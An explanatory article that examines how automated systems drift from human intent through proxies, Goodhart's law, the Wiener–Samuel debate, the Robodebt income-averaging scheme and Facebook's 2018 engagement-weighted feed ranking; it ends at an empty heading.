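# Can automated systems drift away from human understanding? Ten cases of machines losing track of what people mean and want

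## What drift from human understanding means

People build automated systems around human concepts, such as what a person owes, which patient is sickest, or what makes a good answer to a question. Drift is a growing gap between a system and the concepts or intentions its makers meant it to serve. Training, optimisation, long use or a change in the surrounding world can cause it. The idea applies to a one-line benefits formula as much as to a language model with billions of internal numbers.

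Much of the trouble comes from proxies. A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of what they care about, usually because what they care about is hard to measure. One well-documented case comes from American hospitals.

### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such tool at a large academic hospital, using data outsiders rarely get: the tool's inputs and outputs, together with the patients' later health. The software calculated a risk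 score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. It automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and sent the details of those above the 55th to a primary care doctor, who considered whether the program would help.

The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the software predicted how much patients would cost. Comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, the researchers found that at the same score, the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26.3% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). This happened because unequal access to care holds down spending on Black patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). According to Scientific American's *Racial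 Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of Black patients' spending tended to go on interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or hypertension, so patients with equal costs did not necessarily have equal needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Benjamin's commentary in the same journal, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), the tool would identify twice as many Black patients if developers recalibrated it to the number and severity of active chronic illnesses instead of cost. The software had not malfunctioned. Cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a developer who checked only those measures would have seen good results.

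### Following a system, sharing its concepts, sharing its aim

A system can stay within human understanding in three senses. The first is that people can trace or read how it gets from input to output. The second is that its concepts match theirs, so it groups cases roughly as they would. The third is that its aim, the result its programming or training pushes its outputs towards, is what they want. A system can fail in any one of these senses while still meeting the other two.

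- People cannot follow it: software that reads handwritten postcodes sorts ink into the ordinary ten digits and sends letters where the senders want them, yet nobody can trace how millions of multiplications produce a 7.
- Its concepts do not match: a mail filter with one readable rule, "bin anything containing the word *free*", exists to remove advertising, as its owner wishes, and throws away a friend's question about Friday.
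- Its aim is wrong: a route planner shows every turn on a map and uses "road" and "kilometre" in the driver's own sense, but it minimises distance and the driver wanted the quickest way home.

Failures of concept and failures of aim are hard to tell apart in practice. A nurse who reads the hospital score as "need" would say that the software has a bad concept of need, while an engineer would say that it has the wrong target. Asking which repair would work helps to classify the failure. The hospital software needed a new target, so it makes sense to call this a failure of aim. Publishing the formula would have helped more people understand the software, but it would not have changed any patient's score.

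Being able to follow a system still matters, mainly because it helps people catch the other two failures. Obermeyer and colleagues could isolate the cause of the bias because they knew what the developers had trained the software to predict. Researchers without that access usually have to guess at mechanisms. Legibility is how well a reader can follow what a system writes or does, and interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and how far people can understand it.

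Strictly speaking, the hospital score did not drift, because cost was already a poor stand-in for need when developers chose it. Data from three years show a gap but do not show that it grew. A spam filter that caught last year's advertising but misses this year's has drifted, since earlier records show a good fit. After drift, people can often return to an earlier version or refit the old design to new data. A system that never fitted needs a different target, and training the hospital score on newer cost data would only make it better at predicting costs rather than need. One measurement can reveal a misfit, but a claim of drift needs at least two, taken at different times.

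### How a trained system comes to behave as it does

Most of these systems are trained rather than given rules that somebody wrote out. A programmer sets up a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers.

In supervised training, the model receives examples with the right answers attached, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. For a risk score, an example is a year of one patient's insurance claims, and the answer is some later fact about that patient. Whoever chooses that fact decides what the model is trained to predict, which in this case was costs.

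In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores rather than from a set of correct answers. The model produces a move or a text and receives a score for it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In a game, the score can come from winning or losing. For a chatbot, it often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human approval. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering involved a setup of this kind.

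A model turns each input into a pattern of numbers, called a representation, and training shapes these patterns to help produce the output. Nobody names the numbers in a large network the way a person names those in a small formula. To find out whether a given concept is present, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the concept from the model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it.

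### Four sources of drift

Drift can arise when people or a training procedure optimise a proxy, pushing a measure up until it no longer tracks the goal. Goodhart's law, discussed below, describes this problem.

A second source of drift, which requires no pressure, is a rule that stays fixed while the world changes. For example, a grant might be limited to families who earn less than a certain sum. If prices and wages rise for twenty years and nobody amends the sum, the grant will cover a much smaller and poorer group than its drafters had in mind. A trained model can have the same problem because its parameters reflect the relationships that held when its developers collected the data.

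A third source of drift is training that does not reward readability. A training score usually measures outputs, so two models with equally good outputs earn the same score even if the inner workings of one are much harder to follow. Any readability is therefore a by-product, which further training may preserve or reduce. The same applies to written reasoning, the text a language model produces while working on a problem before it answers. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep that text clear.

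Finally, people stop checking. This worry was in print by the early 1960s. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) reported the argument of David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They wrote that computers produce neat, consistent judgments without hesitation, and that this neatness tempts people to skip value judgments and accept partial results as accurate solutions. In one of their examples, highway planners compute a route from physical factors and never ask whether the road will be ugly. Johnson and Kobler also feared that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge.

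Burck thought the case was one-sided. He objected that Johnson and Kobler argued from supposition, and that a company that abdicated its judgment to a machine would easily lose to smarter competitors. That is a fair point about mistakes that hurt the company itself. It applies much less to the hospital score, where the mistakes hurt patients who were never offered help and had no way of knowing they had been passed over because of a score.

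### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern in past statistics is liable to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". People now state Goodhart's law more loosely, saying that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that go under this name, which is useful because they differ in how much harm they do.

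The mildest, which they call regressional, needs nothing but random error. Suppose that a score is the sum of a true value and an error, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Some case scores 4. How good is it really? Value and error have identical distributions, so nothing about the total favours one over the other, and on average each supplies half:

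expected value = score × (variance of value ÷ variance of score) = 4 × (1 ÷ 2) = 2

Anyone who chose the case for its 4 should expect to be disappointed by two points. The choice was still a good one, since a case picked at random has an expected value of 0, and a case scoring 6 would have been better again, with an expected value of 3. Harder selection widens the gap between score and value while the value goes on rising. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. (The hospital's error was of a worse kind. It was not independent of the patient, because for equally sick people it ran lower if they were Black.)

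Picking higher scores yields better cases on average only while errors remain moderate and the relation between score and value holds at the extremes. The first condition fails if, for example, one record in a thousand contains a typing error that adds 100 points. A score of 100 then almost certainly comes from such an error, and the case behind it is on average no better than any other. Picking the top score would yield an expected value of 0, while picking a score of 4 would yield about 2.

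Value can also fall below where it started. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant covers relationships that look simple over the range people have observed but change outside it. Take an invented formula in which *x* hours of homework a night bring a benefit of *x* − *x*²/4. A school that has only ever set half an hour or less will see benefit rise almost in step with hours, so it sensibly adopts hours as its measure. If it then keeps increasing them, benefit peaks at two hours, returns to zero at four, and falls to −3 at six, far worse than no homework. The hours are measured correctly throughout, but the old relationship no longer holds at the higher values. In other cases the measurement itself fails at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

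In the causal variant, acting on a system can also break the relationship, even when people understood it correctly beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and forgets that many windmills in one place slow the wind. A cruder example is a teacher who alters students' marks. The marks go up, but the students have learned no more than before, and nobody can use the marks to judge who has learned what.

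The last variant, adversarial, involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The social science version is Campbell's law, which holds that relying heavily on a social indicator to make decisions corrupts both the indicator and the process it monitors.

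How badly a proxy fails therefore depends on how hard someone optimises for it and on how it relates to the goal at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially pressing in artificial intelligence because a stronger optimiser searches more possibilities and reaches those extremes sooner than a school board would.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, gave an early and unusually complete statement of the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* on 6 May 1960. He began with an IBM checkers program that rated positions by factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, the program stopped to work out which weighting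 of these factors best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener argued that this refuted the belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it.

Wiener allowed that people might well come to understand any given machine sooner or later, but later could be too late if the machine had already finished its task. An off switch helps only if its owner knows when to press it. Wiener compared the position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

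Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote a version of this passage as an early formulation of the problem of matching an AI system's aims to human values.

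Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had pioneered machine learning with his own checkers program, replied in the same journal on 16 September. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any "intentions" it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. Four years later he made the case at more length to Burck. He said his checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. Machines might one day modify their own rules or design other machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand more than they did then. He conceded one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but thought it about as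 likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", given all the good that computers had done.

Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel denied that a machine could have aims of its own, but Wiener's examples do not require any. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. The hospital software also followed its instructions. As Samuel would have insisted, everything in it came from its developers, including the decision to predict cost, but it still ranked sick people too low.

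The part of Samuel's reply that holds up least well today is its assumption that programmers specify the rules from which any subsidiary aims follow. Programmers of a modern network specify a score and a procedure for raising it, and any resulting rules are contained in numbers that nobody wrote. The case Samuel treated as an exception is now normal, at least in that programmers don't write the rules.

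Wiener's argument also relies too heavily on speed. The hospital software scored each patient once in an enrolment period, which was slow enough for people to keep up, and the comparison that exposed the gap used diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims that already existed.

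## Robodebt: an automated debt rule that departed from the law

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a rule that divided a person's annual pay evenly among the fortnights of the year. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and a later government set up a public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

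### How averaging created debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act, income support depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing this fortnight gets support even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. The tax office held a different figure, the total that each employer had paid the person over a financial year or part of one.

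The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, sets out the process:

1. The department took the recipient's annual pay from tax office data.
2. It spread that sum evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each averaged amount with what the recipient had reported for the same fortnight.
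4. Where the average was higher, it invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would have lost had they really earned the averaged amount.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income each fortnight. The employer tells the tax office that it paid A$26,000.

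13 × 2,000 = 26,000, and 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

The formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work, so 13 honest reports of zero look like undeclared income. Take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The department would therefore demand 13 × 450 = A$5,850 of the A$6,500 this person had received, even though the person owes nothing. The 10% penalty that came with Robodebt debts would raise the bill to A$6,435.

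The annual total and the division are both correct, and the method gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, because the average equals their pay in every fortnight. But many people on benefits don't have a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the method suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

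According to the Royal Commission's overview, the department often averaged income over the employment period the employer had entered, which could be shorter than a year. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. In the example, the department would have raised no debt if the employer had entered the exact dates of the job, and the full debt if the employer had entered the whole year.

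### What the scheme cost

The government adopted the plan in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It began with 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and later added more recent years. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

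In 2020 the government agreed to cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Together, the refunds and the unpaid debts it wrote off totalled A$1.751 billion.

Recipients also sued for compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay a further A$475 million, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. In mid-2028, they expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment. Reuters (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, more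 than the package was supposed to save. It also reported that the inquiry found Robodebt had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides.

### Warnings that did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the law required actual fortnightly income. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being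 prepared.

Many people complained soon after the full online launch in September 2016. That December and January, the media ran many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced errors. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its practical problems, but kept averaging. Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money.

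The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address its concerns. His April 2017 report concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. The anti-corruption investigators found that a second official had intentionally misled him. They cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, and referred nobody for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

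People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, counts around 210 first-level decisions against Robodebt. The government appealed none of them. First-level decisions were unpublished, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that the department had to apply to everyone. Human Services corrected each of these debts but kept averaging. By Carney's calculation, only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

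In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it. Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government's Solicitor-General advised that September that averaged pay could not by itself establish a debt. In November the minister announced that the department would stop relying solely on averaging, and the court declared that such evidence was not enough to prove a debt.

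Robodebt suggests that being able to read a system is not enough to control it. Anyone who can divide can follow the formula, and the lawyers of 2014 needed no technical expertise to see the problem. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, and according to Carney the details stayed secret even after the public knew that a computer was involved. The people who understood the rule best worked in departments that wanted the savings, while those with the strongest reason to object often could not tell how their debts had been calculated.

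### Was automation to blame?

One common view is that the failure was human. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that "it is not the machine that failed" and blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. This view has considerable merit. Officials, not the software, left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Averaging was still unlawful when done by hand. Carney considers it a stretch even to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because it mostly kept an existing comparison of tax and welfare records and removed the people who investigated the results.

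Removing those staff made a large difference, though. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. In the earlier example, those records would have shown 13 payments of A$2,000 followed by none, and there would have been no debt. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

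Not replying now counted against people. Notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and staff deliberately left a phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most people would not reply. Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual pay, without being warned that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

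Automation and the reversed burden of proof contributed to the harm in different ways. If the department had automated the comparison but still had to prove each debt, its staff would have faced a huge backlog of queries. If it had reversed the burden but kept officers on every case, it would have raised unlawful debts much more slowly, and an officer might have noticed the problem. The expected savings depended on doing both. The officials deserve the blame, but automation let them cheaply apply a bad legal theory to hundreds of thousands of people.

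The drift was in how the department used averaging, since the formula itself had never matched the legal meaning of income. Officers had once treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and had averaged only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result reflected their real earnings. From 2015, the department treated the average as proof of what the recipient had earned.

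### Reform in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain in plain language how the process works. Independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and a public body should have the power to audit them. Other recommendations, meant to keep warnings from being lost as they were with Robodebt, include giving Cabinet any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation and having the tribunal publish its significant first-level rulings on social security.

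The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal can now publish anonymised reasons and refer recurring faults to ministers and department heads, and since 2025 officials have had a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Carney thinks these changes give individuals adequate ways to correct errors. He is less hopeful about errors that affect many people at once, since so few cases reach a tribunal. He also points out that it took a court ruling on a point of law to stop Robodebt. A future formula that was lawful but factually wrong might last much longer.

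The general framework for automated decisions does not exist yet. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had since asked the Attorney-General to lead its development. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced her own version, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it, according to an article on Chaney's website.

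From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty may apply even if a person makes the final decision. Carney objects that it covers the use of automation but not how the automation works.

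A second Australian welfare system has drifted in the strict sense. The Targeted Compliance Framework automatically suspends or cancels unemployment payments when people miss their obligations. Carney dates its unlawful operation from April 2022, and the Ombudsman subtitled a 2025 report on it "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't". The responsible department paused some penalties and promised that public servants would always take part in sanction decisions. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department then confirmed some of the most severe penalties would resume in late October 2026, with IT changes and better staff training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

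### The European rules

The European Union already has binding rules on decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, allows such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or where a law authorises them and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can insist that a human steps in and can contest the decision. The regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

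The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. People must be able to oversee and override such a system, and anyone it significantly affects can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

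The AI Act would probably not cover a system like Robodebt, however, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The older data protection regulation applies to simple calculations, such as Robodebt's division by 26, as well as to neural networks.

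## Facebook's 2018 feed ranking: a score meant to measure meaningful contact

A social media feed ranks posts by people who can see which of their posts do well and write the next one accordingly, whereas the Robodebt formula used records of wages already paid. In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, began to rank its News Feed with a score it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, saying it wanted people to have more contact with friends and family. Within a year, some of its researchers were warning that the score rewarded outrage. Their warnings became public after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021.

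### How feed ranking works

People write far more posts than anyone can read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the usual solution, in which software picks a set of candidate posts for each user and puts them in order, with advertisements in between. The order mostly depends on engagement, meaning what users do with a post, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. For each candidate, a trained model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each action. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

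score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

The company's staff choose the weights. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal web page, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. A 20% chance of a like therefore added 0.1 to a tweet's score, while a 5% chance of a reply added 0.675.

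The leaked documents contain the weights, which Facebook kept secret. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" 5, and a "significant" comment 30. A reshare earned 5 points without added text and 30 if it was significant. In the CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz adds that a significant comment needed only about five words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

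In an invented example where the multiplier for friends is 1, a user's friends share two posts. One is a holiday photo and the other starts an argument about immigration.

| Action | Points | Chance (photo) | Score (photo) | Chance (row) | Score (row) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 8% | 2.40 |
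| Total | | | 0.95 | | 2.95 |

The argument ranks first, with three times the photo's score, although the user is eight times as likely to like the photo. Most of its score comes from the 8% chance of a comment, and an insulting comment counts as much as a kind one. If the argument were between strangers, the multiplier would cut its score to 0.885, just below the photo's. An argument with a relative would keep its full score. Facebook conceded something like this in a 2021 staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, which said that everyone has "a rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, and that the 2018 change made people more likely to see their posts.

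The real calculation was much more complicated. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the software could use more than 10,000 signals.

### Where the weights came from

Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would prioritise posts that started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. The leaked documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

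Facebook built the first version of the score in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Metz reports that respondents cared more about who responded to them than about how, and that many placed little value on having their posts reshared. A reshare could still earn 30 points. Staff also drew on experiments in which some people received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, rather than whether the contact was worth having. To that extent, the score didn't fit its purpose from the start, like the hospital score that predicted cost.

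The new ranking did well at first by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using the site each day. (The documents seem to disagree about whether people spent more time there. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 note that Metz describes, people spent longer on their feeds.) Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

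### Publishers and parties adapt

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed tended to get more clicks when they drew negative comments, and then found the same pattern in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

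Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Comments may have been a fair sign of worthwhile contact when most came from friends responding to each other's news. Once comments increased a post's reach, professionals wrote posts to provoke them, and comments became a weaker sign of the contact Facebook wanted. These posts also entered the pool the software chose from, so even a neutral ranking would have had angrier posts to rank.

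No one has published a comparison of the link between comments and worthwhile contact before and after 2018. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and BuzzFeed, whose traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, had an interest in blaming the ranking. An outside firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could alone explain the rise. The drift is still believable because publishers and political parties in several countries, with little in common, reported the same change at about the same time, and some of them admitted to behaviour that reflected badly on them.

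### Facebook's defence and the later weights

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of picking quotations to suggest that hard trade-offs had one right answer. In its memo, Facebook defended the ranking change itself, saying that research on well-being had driven it. Facebook also said that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. These are reasonable points against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they do not answer the researchers' narrower finding that the score gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier.

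Facebook changed the weights slowly. The "angry" emoji had counted as five likes. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click it on things they disliked, but doing so got them more of the same. In 2018 Facebook cut every reaction to four points. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news, but executives rejected a proposal to weight the emojis differently. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 points each.

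Merrill and Oremus report that after Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. But the change doesn't reverse the ranking in the example above. Even if all the reactions to the row are angry and all those to the photo are "love", the row still scores higher, 2.45 to 0.80, because most of its score comes from comments.

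A bigger fix was to remove what staff called "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as they were reshared from person to person. Facebook did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020, which reduced false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to one manager's notes, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the company was judging a fix to the score by how it affected that same score.

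Facebook could demote a post that its software classified as harmful by halving its score. This worked for an average post, which had a few hundred points. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion, which was high enough to keep a post at the top of the feed even when halved.

### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users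 then rated all the tweets in random order.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

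Platforms could instead ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues also simulated this by reordering each user's roughly twenty tweets according to the user's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated wishes can therefore be partisan too. However, the pool of tweets was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets by opponents for users to choose.

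Researchers can also learn what people care about by asking about their values in general. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to label the values, such as caring or tradition, that posts expressed. The correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

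Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they often reply in order to argue, and in X's published weights a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post would then get more posts to argue with. This explanation fits the Facebook documents well, but it is based on little data. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, the usable records came from 149 people, and nobody has tested this feedback loop in an experiment.

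### Does ranking change people's politics?

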